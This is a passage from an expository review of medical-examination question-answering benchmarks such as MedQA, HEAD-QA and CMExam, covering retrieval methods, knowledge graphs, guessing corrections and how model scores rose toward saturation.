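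Jin, Pan and colleagues argue that patient cases usually require several steps of reasoning. In one example, a 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. His forearm is wasting and has weak reflexes, while his leg is stiff and has an abnormal reflex in the foot. This combination suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Some of his relatives have had "musculoskeletal problems", which suggests an inherited form. To choose the correct answer, the gene SOD1, the candidate also has to know that mutations in it can cause inherited ALS.

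A question's format only partly indicates how much reasoning it requires, though. Jin, Pan and colleagues also mention a young woman with recurrent headaches on alternating sides, nausea, and pain that gets worse with noise or bright light. This description suggests migraine almost at once, while the Hirschsprung item, with its one-line history, can take more steps. The 98% figure for the United States therefore shows that the American questions are about patients, but it is weaker evidence of how much reasoning they require.

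### How much of the knowledge is in textbooks

Two medical experts found support in textbooks for 88 of 100 American MedQA questions, 100 of 100 from mainland China and 87 of 100 from Taiwan. For the mainland questions, Jin, Pan and colleagues had collected 33 Chinese textbooks that serve as the official preparation for the examination. They used the same 18 English textbooks for the Taiwanese and American questions, because medical students in Taiwan use the same textbooks as American students. Each collection contains more than 12 million tokens.

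The result suggests that the examinations cover a large but bounded body of knowledge. A candidate who had learned a set of standard books would know the facts needed for most of the questions, even without years of clinical work or access to research journals. The perfect score for mainland China is not very surprising, because the authorities had designated those books for the examination. For the pharmacists' examination, Li and colleagues could likewise rely mainly on the official guide, whose 20 chapters cover most of what candidates need.

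A physician who searches for evidence already knows what to look for, so the check does not show that an untrained reader with the same books could answer the questions. An untrained reader who looked up Hirschsprung disease would have to recognise that a remark about RET mattered and then follow it to a chapter on the thyroid. Getting a machine to find the right paragraph is a separate problem.

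### Knowledge that belongs to one country

Human bodies work in much the same way everywhere, but medical practice and the law do not. China's licensing examination for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine is an extreme case. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TCMD*, reproduce its official specification, which divides 600 questions among five areas:

| Area | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
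| Clinical practice of traditional Chinese medicine | 50% | 300 |
| Foundations, including herbal medicine and prescriptions | 23.33% | 140 |
| Western medicine | 20% | 120 |
| Classical texts | 3.33% | 20 |
| Medical ethics and health law | 3.33% | 20 |

The classical texts include *Huangdi's Internal Classic*, which is about two thousand years old. A Spanish specialist could not be expected to know it, and would also have trouble with the 20 questions on ethics and Chinese health regulations. The ordinary medical examination has local content too. Wu and colleagues list medical humanities among its 20 subjects, and CMExam has a separate label for law and ethics.

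Traditional medicine also comes up in questions about modern drugs. In one NLPEC question, the candidate must pick the pair of medicines that do not contain the same drug. One wrong option combines hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, with Zhenju tablets, a Chinese preparation that already contains it. A foreign pharmacist might know hydrochlorothiazide well but not know that it is in the tablets.

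Early results from language models also suggest that this knowledge is local. In the 2023 tests on CMExam, GPT-4 answered 74.4% of the questions on cancers correctly but only 44.3% of those on the disease patterns of traditional medicine. ChatGLM, a much smaller Chinese model that the researchers had trained on other CMExam questions, scored 51.9% and 47.9%. It is more likely that GPT-4 was trained on little text about traditional medicine than that these questions were just harder, since harder questions would not be expected to put the weaker model ahead.

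National guidelines are a less visible source of local content. When examiners ask for the preferred first drug, as in the NLPEC question on hepatitis B, the right answer depends on the recommendations in force in that country and year. Translation does not remove this dependence. The English version of HEAD-QA still has the answers that Spanish examiners considered correct when they wrote the exam.

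### What a broad sample is good for

The main argument for these datasets is their breadth. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez complained that surface-level knowledge was often enough for the popular English benchmarks of the time. Jin, Pan and colleagues made a similar point about science questions for schoolchildren, such as which object would let the most heat through. Medical examinations are much harder to pass with a narrow approach. A program built around antibiotics would do well on a few questions but fail those on nursing, genetics and ethics.

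A large sample also makes the average score fairly precise. If a program gets 90% on the 1,273 American test items, and these are a random sample of similar questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way. Scores on a single subject are much less precise. A program that gets 10 of 20 questions on the Chinese classics right has a margin of about 22 points. An exam of fixed length that covers more fields has fewer questions on each, so the score for each field has a larger margin of error.

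An overall score can also hide a complete gap in knowledge. A candidate who missed all 40 questions on the classics, ethics and law could still get 560 out of 600, when 360 is enough to pass. Not knowing an ancient text probably won't harm most patients, but not knowing the rules on consent could.

Sceptics can object that an exam covering many fields still tests only facts, and only those that fit into a short question with one agreed answer. Defenders can reply that patient cases make candidates apply facts to an unfamiliar patient. This reply is fair for the man with ALS, whose signs a candidate has to interpret before any fact about SOD1 is useful. It is much weaker for the 75% of mainland Chinese questions in the MedQA sample that ask for a single piece of knowledge.

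The datasets also leave out parts of the examinations they come from. China's medical licensing examination includes a clinical skills assessment that simulates the diagnosis and treatment of patients, but CMExam contains only written questions. Removing duplicates and questions that depend on images or tables reduced the collection from 96,161 questions to 68,119, and the CMExam paper acknowledges that this may have made the dataset less balanced. The paper warns against using the dataset to judge an individual's medical competence, which is the purpose of the examination.

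## Answering without a supplied passage

Examination items lack the passage that a reading-comprehension test supplies. Several textbooks probably contain a sentence that answers the meningitis item, but nobody has marked it, and the dataset does not specify which book to use. Li and colleagues add that the relevant extracts from a reference book often do not state the answer outright, so a system also needs background knowledge.

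The search step is hard to train without marked passages, which let researchers correct a program each time it returns the wrong text. With examination items, researchers see only whether the final choice was right, and a program may pick the right option after finding a useless text. The options partly make up for this, because a program only has to compare four or five candidate answers, not write one.

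### Two meanings of "context"

Researchers use the word "context" for the passage that supports an answer, but also for the facts about the patient. In one MedQA item, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for an enzyme they release, but a culture grows no bacteria. The candidate has to choose the most likely cause from four options, and the correct answer is the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The question gives these facts about the patient but not the supporting passage, which is in an internal medicine textbook and links this pattern of urine results to chlamydial infection in men. Jin, Pan and colleagues print the passage in their paper to explain the item, but a program has to find it among 231,581 paragraphs.

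In *Interpretable Multi-Step Reasoning with Knowledge Extraction on Complex Healthcare Question Answering*, Liu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) define the HEAD-QA task so that the question includes a description, but the system must retrieve the supporting documents itself. They observe that the description alone does not give enough clues to the answer.

The complaint that examination questions lack context therefore applies to supporting passages but mostly not to patient facts. In the question about the man from Cancún, someone has already asked the man about travel and sexual partners, ordered the right urine tests and recorded the results. The vignette includes a few irrelevant facts, such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, which might tempt a candidate to choose lupus, one of the distractors. But it also includes all the relevant facts, and a system that had to get them from the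 patient would face a different and harder task.

### Search alone

The simplest method uses a search engine and no reading at all. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez applied it to HEAD-QA with Wikipedia as the text collection:

1. Join the stem to each option in turn, which gives four or five queries.
2. Send each query to the search engine and note the score of the best-matching article.
3. Choose the option whose query got the highest score.

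The search engine scores an article by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. A common rule gives a word the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 short texts and the word "antibiotic" is in 100 of them. Using base-10 logarithms, its weight is log(1,000/100) = 1. The words "meningitis" and "influenzae" and the names of the four drugs in the meningitis item are each in 10 texts, so each has a weight of 2. The table gives the scores of four invented texts, ignoring the other words in the stem.

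| Text and the query words it contains | Stem + gentamicin | Stem + erythromycin | Stem + ciprofloxacin | Stem + cefotaxime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cefotaxime: antibiotic, meningitis, influenzae, cefotaxime | 5 | 5 | 5 | **7** |
| Ciprofloxacin: antibiotic, meningitis, ciprofloxacin | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Erythromycin: antibiotic, influenzae, erythromycin | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gentamicin: antibiotic, gentamicin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
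| Best match | 5 | 5 | 5 | **7** |

The program correctly picks cefotaxime, but only by matching words. If the text on gentamicin also warned against using the drug alone for meningitis caused by *Haemophilus influenzae*, it would contain all the right words, and gentamicin would score 7 as well. The engine that Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez used also counts repeated words and pairs of neighbouring words, but it cannot distinguish a recommendation from a warning either.

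Even so, this method answered 34.6% of the English version of HEAD-QA correctly, compared with 23.8% for random guessing. It did best on pharmacy (38.7%) and biology (37.9%), whose stems are short, and worst on medicine (30.3%). It also beat four neural systems (programs that learn from examples), which scored between 27.5% and 29.1%. Two of these looked for a phrase in the retrieved articles that answered the question, then chose the option that shared the most words with it. The other two estimated whether a retrieved sentence implied the statement formed by combining the stem with an option.

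The neural systems had learned to read from other material, such as questions about Wikipedia articles and school science, not from medical examinations. Their scores are close to the 28.1% that Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez got on the Spanish version by always choosing the longest option. One system often extracted a phrase that shared no words with any option and then chose the longest one, so its 28.5% is weak evidence that it understood anything. The comparison shows that these systems transferred badly to medicine, but not that reading is useless.

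### A search program and a reader

To improve accuracy, Jin, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks, called readers, on MedQA's own questions. A search program first picked paragraphs from the medical textbooks. The reader then took those paragraphs, the stem and one option, and scored the option. The system chose the option with the highest score. Most of the readers were versions of BERT, a Google language model that researchers can adapt to a task with a few thousand examples.

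The search program used a variant of BM25, a standard refinement of the word weights above. In its usual form, a word that occurs f times in a paragraph contributes

weight × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L/A)),

where L is the length of the paragraph, A is the average length, and k and b are constants that the researcher sets. For the American questions the team set k to 0.9 and b to 0.35. In a paragraph of average length, a word that occurs once then contributes 1 times its weight, a word that occurs twice 1.31 times, and a word that occurs ten times only 1.74 times. A paragraph cannot win by repeating one word. For the English questions, the team also used a medical dictionary program to strip out words with no medical meaning.

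| Questions | Search alone | Best reader | Search found full evidence | Search found no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 36.1% | 36.7% | 24% | 68% |
| Taiwan (traditional Chinese) | 34.8% | 42.0% | 60% | 23.3% |
| Mainland China (simplified Chinese) | 37.8% | 70.1% | 75% | 4% |

The first two columns give accuracy on the test questions, where guessing would get 25%. (The paper's introduction swaps the figures for Taiwan and mainland China.) The last two columns give the judgments of the doctors who reviewed the top 25 paragraphs for about 100 questions from each place. They found partial evidence for the remaining questions.

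On the American questions, the best reader beat plain search by 0.6 percentage points, or about eight of the 1,273 questions, and four of the six BERT-type readers did worse than search. Jin, Pan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the search step rather than the textbooks, since a reader cannot use evidence that the search fails to retrieve.

A rough calculation supports this explanation for the United States but not for Taiwan. A perfect reader that answered every question with full evidence and guessed the rest would get about 43% of the American questions right (24% plus a quarter of the remaining 76%), 70% of the Taiwanese and 81% of the mainland Chinese. The actual readers fell short by about 6 points on the American questions, 28 on the Taiwanese and 11 on the mainland Chinese. For Taiwan, the search program often found the necessary evidence and the reader still failed. The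 team had translated the Taiwanese questions into English by machine but judged the translations good enough, so the cause is unclear.

The reader also received less text than the doctors did. It could take in at most 512 tokens. A typical American question stem uses 117 tokens and a typical paragraph 55, which left room for about seven of the 25 paragraphs. When the search program found evidence for an American question, that evidence was among the first five paragraphs only 31% of the time and was never first.

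### Why a patient's description makes a poor search query

Searching by shared words works when the question and the answer use the same vocabulary. But a long vignette usually describes a patient, while the textbook passage that answers the question is about a disease or drug the vignette never names. Jin, Pan and colleagues describe two ways this makes the search fail.

One kind of search failure occurs when the findings in a question are too common. A 67-year-old man who smokes a pack a day and has a mild cough comes to a new clinic feeling well, and the candidate has to choose a test. The correct answer is an abdominal ultrasound. The usual reason is that American guidelines recommend one scan for a swollen aorta in men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked, but the description doesn't mention the aorta or screening. The search program returned paragraphs about lung cancer, urinary infections,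 cholesterol and tobacco addiction, which all match some part of the description.

In the other kind, the question needs two steps and the search completes only one. In one question, a woman with badly controlled diabetes gives birth to a large baby, who becomes jittery within an hour and then has what looks like a seizure. The correct answer is an overgrowth of the insulin-producing cells in the baby's pancreas, which had adapted to the mother's high blood sugar. The program returned mostly paragraphs about managing diabetes in pregnant women, because most of the question, and so most of the matching words, were about the mother.

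Adding an answer option to the query helps little on the American questions, even though one of the options names the disease. An option averages 3.5 tokens and the stem 117, so the four queries are nearly the same and return nearly the same paragraphs. In the meningitis item, however, the drug name is a large part of the query. This difference probably explains much of the gap between short and long questions in both HEAD-QA and MedQA.

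*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 search programs found the textbook passages that supported the diagnosis in 118 diagnostic questions from MedQA. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 2.6. MedCPT, which compares meanings and was trained on PubMed searches, scored 2.0. The best program scored 19.9.

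The most effective remedy was to guess the answer before searching. One search program's score rose from 16.7 to 40.3 when OpenAI's model o3-mini answered the question first and its answer was used as the search query. Models that guessed better also found better passages. This slightly weakens the case for looking things up, because a system that can guess the diagnosis well enough to search for it has less need of the passage. The search can still confirm or correct the guess, as when a doctor looks up a suspected disease.

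Liu and colleagues had tried a related idea on HEAD-QA in 2020. Their system, MurKe, finds the most relevant Wikipedia article, adds the useful part to its internal representation of the question, and searches again. At each step it estimates how strongly the article supports each option. MurKe scored 44.4% on the whole dataset without training on HEAD-QA questions, and 46.7% on the test set after training on them. A simpler program that repeated the word search with new keywords scored 34.9% on the whole dataset, almost the same as a single search. Most of the gain therefore came from the trained parts that decided what to keep from each article.

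### Adding a database of medical facts

Textbook prose is not the only possible source of evidence. Li and colleagues combined it with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (entecavir, indication, chronic hepatitis B). Theirs was a Chinese graph covering 11,076 diseases and 18,471 drugs. The system, KMQA, answers a pharmacy question as follows:

1. Before it sees any questions, its language model practises on about 1.2 million facts from the graph. It receives two terms, such as a drug and a disease, and has to name the relation between them.
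2. For each option, BM25 searches the official guide and other reference texts with the stem and the option as the query.
3. The language model reads the best passage together with the stem and the option, and compares the option with each of the others.
4. The system looks up facts about the option in the graph, rewrites them as short sentences and keeps the three closest in meaning to the question.
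5. It also looks for chains of up to three links between the terms in the question and in the option. One chain runs from chronic hepatitis B to cirrhosis, a related disease, and from there to entecavir, a treatment for it.
6. It combines all this into one score per option and chooses the highest.

In the hepatitis B item, the retrieved passage lists several drugs used against the disease, including two of the answer options, ribavirin and entecavir. The passage alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. The graph lists chronic hepatitis B as an indication for entecavir, which is enough to choose it here. But the question asks for the preferred first drug, and an indication is only an approved use, so this fact would not have been enough if two options had shared the indication.

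To find out which parts of the system mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured accuracy on the 2,500 development questions:

| Version of KMQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 67.9% |
| Without the chains of links | 67.1% |
| Without the practice on relations | 66.4% |
| Without the facts looked up for each option | 65.2% |
| Without the graph as a source of knowledge | 64.6% |
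| Without the textbook passages | 45.3% |
| With no outside information | 38.9% |

Removing the textbook passages lowered the score by about 23 points, while removing the graph lowered it by about 3. The chains of links accounted for 0.8 points, or 20 questions, which could easily be chance. The graph may have mattered a little more on the official questions, where the complete system scored 57.1%, compared with 52.2% for the same language model without the additions. With a larger language model, the complete system scored 61.8%, which Li and colleagues count as a pass.

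The last row is ambiguous because Li and colleagues label this version "only option" but elsewhere describe it as receiving the question and the options without external information. If the label is literal, the program did not see the question but still got nearly twice the score expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues also sorted 50 of the system's errors on the official questions by cause:

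| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 44% | Neither source explained the abbreviation "p.c." |
| Misleading evidence | 32% | A passage about one drug made another look right |
| Weak reasoning | 14% | The system missed that two medicines contain the same drug |
| Arithmetic | 10% | The system could not work out a dilution of ethanol |

One of the misleading passages came up in a question about a drug that drivers and people who work at heights should avoid. The correct answer is chlorpheniramine, an allergy drug that causes drowsiness. The system chose pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, because a passage warned that certain cold tablets containing it make people sleepy. But the same passage explained that the sleepiness comes from another ingredient, which belongs to the same class as chlorpheniramine. Fifty errors are a small sample, but 38 of them came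 from missing or misleading evidence, which agrees with the MedQA finding that search was the main weakness.

### Closed-book models, with and without textbooks

Researchers can test how much a passage helps a large language model by asking it the same questions twice, once closed-book and once with retrieved text in the prompt. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

For each question in HEAD-QA v2, Correa-Guillén and colleagues used MedCPT to retrieve two fragments of under 1,000 characters from the 18 English textbooks that came with MedQA. Four open models then answered the questions in English and in Spanish.

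| Model | English, closed-book | English, with textbooks | Spanish, closed-book | Spanish, with textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 66.5% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 70.6% | 69.8% | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 56.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |

Adding the retrieved text lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons. The correlation between the text's relevance and the correctness of the answer was 0.07, so relevance accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in correctness. Correa-Guillén and colleagues suggest that the models did not use the text effectively, that they could often rely on what they had learned in training, or that the text was not relevant enough.

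The last explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Relevance here seems to mean the similarity score that MedCPT assigns, and a fragment can closely match a question's topic without containing the answer. Zhang and colleagues found MedCPT slightly worse than plain word matching on MedQA's diagnostic questions. The books were also American, while the questions came from Spanish examiners. The low correlation therefore shows that the program's measure of relevance did not predict correct answers, but not how the models would perform if they received the right page.

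In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts judge the passages retrieved for 100 patient questions and 100 USMLE-style vignettes, again with MedCPT as the search program. Only 15.5% of the top 16 passages for the vignettes contained anything a good answer needed, and for 37% of the vignettes none did. On 308 practice questions, accuracy with retrieval fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for the small Llama model.

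Poor search was only part of the problem. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received, and the small Llama model cited about a quarter. When the search missed a needed fact, the models were also less likely to include that fact than when they answered without search. For the small Llama model, the share of these facts it included fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Irrelevant text evidently made the models leave out facts they could otherwise supply, which would explain how giving a model a textbook can lower its score.

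### When passages do help

Wu and colleagues greatly improved a model's score on 494 questions from China's 2022 medical licensing examination. They searched 53 Chinese medical textbooks once for each answer option and gave the model the best passage from each search. In another test, they gave it similar questions with answers from a bank of 381,149 past and practice questions.

| Model | No help | Textbook passages | Similar questions | Both |
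|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 71.7% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

These books matched the examination in language and country, and the older GPT-3.5 lacked more of the knowledge in them. The gain also depended on the type of question. Passages raised GPT-3.5's score from 49.2% to 68.5% on knowledge questions, but only from 52.1% to 58.2% on patient cases. GPT-4 gained 6.6 points on knowledge questions and nothing on patient cases, as one would expect if the cases make poor search queries.

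Similar questions helped GPT-4 much more than textbooks did. The question bank dates from before the 2022 examination, so it cannot contain the test itself, but examiners test the same facts repeatedly. An old question and its answer may state a fact in the form a new question needs. Using the bank is therefore more like revising from past papers than consulting a reference book.

Kim and colleagues also showed that better search can repair some of the damage. They had the model write out its reasoning, searched with that text, and removed irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgements. On five sets of medical questions, this version beat ordinary RAG for all nine models tested. Its gains over closed-book answering were mostly smaller for stronger models, and the two strongest gained nothing. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical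 Question Answering* (2026) likewise reports a significant improvement on MedQA, with the best results coming from rewriting the question, searching by meaning, and re-sorting the results with a second program.

The least favourable results for retrieval come from Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four text collections. The best combination usually beat closed-book answering by no more than one or two points, and changing the model mattered much more than changing the collection. They conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, not search quality alone.

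Their evidence for this is indirect, because similar scores from different collections could also mean that the searches were all equally poor, and no experts checked the passages. Some of their results are also odd. On MedQA, the 70B Llama model scored 89.1% closed-book, 81.1% with medical textbooks and 91.7% with posts from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site. It is hard to believe that the posts contained better medicine than the textbooks. The small Llama model scored 83.8% on MedQA in their tests, but 49.4% in Kim and colleagues' tests on questions from Medbullets, one of MedQA's sources. With differences that large between test set-ups, a gain or loss of a point or two is hard to interpret. The expert judgements are better evidence, and they suggest both causes, since the searches missed most of what was needed and the models neglected much of what the searches found.

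The results suggest that passages help most when the model lacks the knowledge, the books match the examination and the answer is a single fact. The strongest models of 2026 probably gain little from passages on examination questions, although they would gain more on questions about a newly approved drug or a changed guideline.

A passage can also be useful when it does not raise the score, because a doctor can check it. But the models in Kim and colleagues' study did not cite reliably even when given passages. More than half of the retrieved passages they cited were irrelevant. The small Llama model also took about a third of its references from outside the retrieved text, and the team could not verify the existence of 77% of those it sampled.

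## How answers are scored, and how scores rose

A model that answers 1,233 of MedQA's 1,273 American test questions correctly has an accuracy of 96.9%. To judge an accuracy, a reader also needs to know the score expected from random guessing and the score a human candidate needs to pass.

### Guessing

The chance level is the score a blind guesser can expect, which is 1/m for questions with m options, or 25% for four options and 20% for five. HEAD-QA v2 has 12,751 questions, 2,657 with five options and the rest with four, so its chance level is 24.0%. Warner and colleagues score it by plain accuracy, which gives a lucky guess as much credit as a known answer.

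Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/m.

Solving this for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (m × accuracy − 1) / (m − 1).

The best model that Jin, Pan and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 36.7% on the American questions, which have four options. Corrected for guessing, that score is (4 × 0.367 − 1)/3, or about 16%. A system that could answer 16% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about the same.

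Deleting one wrong option from each American question raised the chance level from 20% to 25%. A system that can answer 16% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score about 32.5% with five options and 36.7% with four. The gain is (1 − k)/20, where k is the share of questions the system can answer, so it is at most five percentage points and only a quarter of a point when k is 95%.

The formula assumes that a system either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. A system that always ruled out one of four options and guessed among the other three would score 33.3% on average. The formula would estimate that it knows 11% of the answers, although it knows none outright. The corrected score is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

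### Spain's penalty and the ten best candidates

Spain's exam corrects for guessing by awarding three points for a right answer, deducting one for a wrong answer, and giving none for a blank. With four options, a blind guess has an expected value of 3 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0. In 2013 and 2014, when questions had five options, a blind guess lost 0.2 points on average.

Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez used this rule to compare their best program, a search engine that worked on the English translation, with the human candidates of 2016. The program answered every question, so the number it got right can be calculated from its points and the number of questions in each exam paper.

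| Field | Program's right answers | Program's points | Pass mark | Average of ten best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 of 228 | 168 | 219 | 627.1 |
| Medicine | 89 of 232 | 124 | 207 | 592.2 |
| Nursing | 75 of 223 | 77 | 180 | 515.2 |
| Pharmacy | 90 of 228 | 132 | 201 | 575.5 |
| Psychology | 73 of 230 | 62 | 210 | 602.1 |
| Chemistry | 81 of 231 | 93 | 185 | 529.1 |

The program failed in all six fields. In medicine it had 89 right answers and 143 wrong ones, which gives 267 − 143 = 124 points. A human candidate could have passed with only 69 right answers by leaving the rest blank. Dividing points by three gives the number of right answers after correcting for guessing, which is about 41 for the program, 69 for a candidate at the pass mark and 197 for the ten best. By this formula, the program got its other 48 right answers by luck.

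In every field, the pass mark equals 35% of the ten best candidates' average score, rounded down. The ministry therefore seems to have set the marks relative to the strongest candidates, although Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez do not give the official rule. If so, the same exam could be harder to pass in a year with better candidates. Under the January 2027 rules, any score above zero is enough to qualify for the ranking, so the 2019 search program would have qualified in all six fields, presumably near the bottom.

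The best model that Correa-Guillén and colleagues tested on the enlarged dataset answered 83.3% of the Spanish questions correctly. They also calculated scores with the Spanish penalty, but some of those are higher than the accuracy for the same test, which is impossible if the penalty only lowers scores, so the accuracies are the safer figures. Correcting for guessing lowers 83.3% to about 78%. The ten best candidates of 2016 earned roughly 85% of the available points, averaged over the six fields, so the model probably scored well above the old pass mark but below the top candidates.

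### Did a program pass the pharmacists' examination?

Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that their KMQA system "passes the exam" for Chinese pharmacists with 61.8%, against a fixed pass mark of 60%. It answered 340 of 550 questions correctly and needed 330 to pass.

Ten questions is a small margin on a test of this length. The 95% interval around 61.8% runs from about 57.7% to 65.9%, so the pass mark is well inside it. If KMQA's real accuracy on such questions were exactly 60%, it would still get 340 or more right about one time in five. Chance also affected Li and colleagues' control, in which random guessing scored 22.8% on the same questions instead of the expected 20%.

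The choice of questions matters more. According to Li and colleagues, this part of the examination has 600 questions, and the 50 missing from NLPEC have more than one correct answer. KMQA always picks exactly one option, so it could not have fully answered any of those 50. If an incomplete answer earns nothing, its 340 right answers out of 600 give it a failing score of 56.7%.

*Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes four units in the examination, covering pharmaceutical foundations, law and ethics, dispensing, and clinical integration. KMQA was apparently tested on only the last. It scored clearly higher than plain search, which got 34.1% on the same questions, but it did not pass the examination that human candidates sit.

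Later models passed by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues collected 2,306 questions from all four units of the 2017–2021 examinations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.0% correctly. Its accuracy was 92.6% on the single-answer questions but only 61.5% on the 192 with several correct answers, where it had to choose every correct option. Leaving out multiple-answer questions, as NLPEC does, therefore raises scores.

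Wang and colleagues report 76.1% for OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, but their counts for the separate exam papers add up to 1,654 right answers, or 71.7%. Although both figures are above 60%, the model fell below that on two foundations papers, scoring 50.0% for 2017 and 57.1% for 2018.

### From 37% to 97% on MedQA

The American part of MedQA has the longest record of scores, because researchers have kept using the same 1,273 test questions.

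| Year | System | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Wrong answers, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best reader of Jin, Pan and colleagues | 36.7% | 15.6% | 806 |
| 2022 | Best model trained specially for the task | 50.3% | 33.7% | 633 |
| 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 60.2% | 46.9% | 507 |
| 2022 | Med-PaLM (Google) | 67.6% | 56.8% | 412 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.1% | 81.5% | 177 |
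| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5% | 82.0% | 172 |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini (Google) | 91.1% | 88.1% | 113 |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) and GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 94.7% | 92.9% | 68 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9% | 95.8% | 40 |

The Med-PaLM figure is from *ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026), a collection of questions about dementia. Most of the others are from *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested fourteen models in September 2026 and compared them with earlier results. It puts the human pass mark at 60% and expert performance at 87%. Both numbers come from earlier work and are only rough guides. By these guides, Codex passed by 0.2 points in 2022, and the best models of 2023 came within a point of the experts.

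The largest jump was from Med-PaLM to GPT-4, a general model not adapted to medicine, which gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. Small models have since improved too. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has nine billion parameters and can run on a hospital's own computers, scored 91.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, well above GPT-4's score in 2023.

Part of the rise comes from letting models reason at length before they answer. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) put all 1,273 questions to 28 set-ups in October 2026, closed-book and without images. Kimi K2.5 got 94.5% with reasoning on and 85.0% with it off. Raising the reasoning effort above low made little difference in the three models tested this way, and one of them did slightly worse.

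Thirteen of the 28 set-ups were decision models, which return a choice with a probability for each option instead of writing text. They were cheap and fast, several taking about a third of a second per question, but the best scored 89.1%.

Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable, even on identical questions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests and 83.8% in those of Freyer and colleagues, who asked only for the letter of the answer. Scores also depend on how failed responses are treated. Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten retries when a model returned no usable answer, then counted any remaining failures as wrong. The retries, which a human candidate who ran out of time would not get, raised GLM-5's score from 89.7% to 95.0%.

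### What scores near the ceiling no longer show

In the October comparison, eleven of the fifteen text-generating set-ups scored between 94.1% and 96.9%, and the top two differed by one question. The leader's 95% interval runs from 95.8% to 97.7% and overlaps with those of its nearest rivals, so their ranking could easily change with different questions. By the standard formula, a test would need about 5,300 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model at 96% from one at 97%. Comparing the models question by question reduces that number, but MedQA has only 1,273 questions.

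Most of those questions no longer help to separate models. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve models in their main comparison, including some weak ones, answered 668 of the 1,273 correctly, and all twelve missed 12. The differences among the best models therefore depend on a few dozen questions.

Some of the test's answer keys are probably wrong. The physicians who checked the test for Google judged about 2.9% of the keys, or roughly 37, to be wrong. If they were right, a doctor who answered every question correctly would score about 97.1%, or 1,236 out of 1,273. GPT-6.1 Sol got 1,233. The 40 questions it missed may not be the disputed ones, and some of the disputed keys may be correct. But a model that scored 99% would probably have learned some of the question writers' mistakes, so a further rise would be weak evidence that models had become better at medicine.

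Missing images seem to affect scores less. When Freyer and colleagues excluded 108 questions that might depend on images, the top-scoring model's accuracy went from 96.86% to 96.91%, and no model's accuracy changed by much more than a percentage point.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only the licensing-examination benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores have no room left to rise. Their best score on India's MedMCQA was 83.8%, below the 90% they give for human experts. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, their best was 81.6%. But GPT-4 had already scored 81.2% on PubMedQA in 2023. Since scores there have barely risen in three years while models have improved elsewhere, PubMedQA may also have reached its ceiling, at a lower score, perhaps because some of its answers are debatable. Blank options and missing units probably lower MedMCQA's ceiling as well. Ren and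 colleagues worry that EHRNoteQA, a set of questions about patients' records, may be saturated too, because GPT-4 already scores above 90% on it.

Small subsets of a benchmark reach their limit sooner. Zhao and colleagues tested 33 models on the 41 HEAD-QA questions about dementia, and five models tied for the best score with 38 right. A subset this small cannot rank strong models in the one field its builders care about.

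### Harder questions and adaptive tests

Harder questions spread the scores out again. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used 303 practice cases from Medbullets, and every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on them than on MedQA. The six larger models were 9.9 points apart, compared with 5.9 on MedQA. But with so few questions, the margin of error was about four points either way, and the top models' ranges still overlapped. A useful replacement would need many hard questions. Withholding the answer options also lowers scores sharply, but it changes the task from choosing an answer to producing one.

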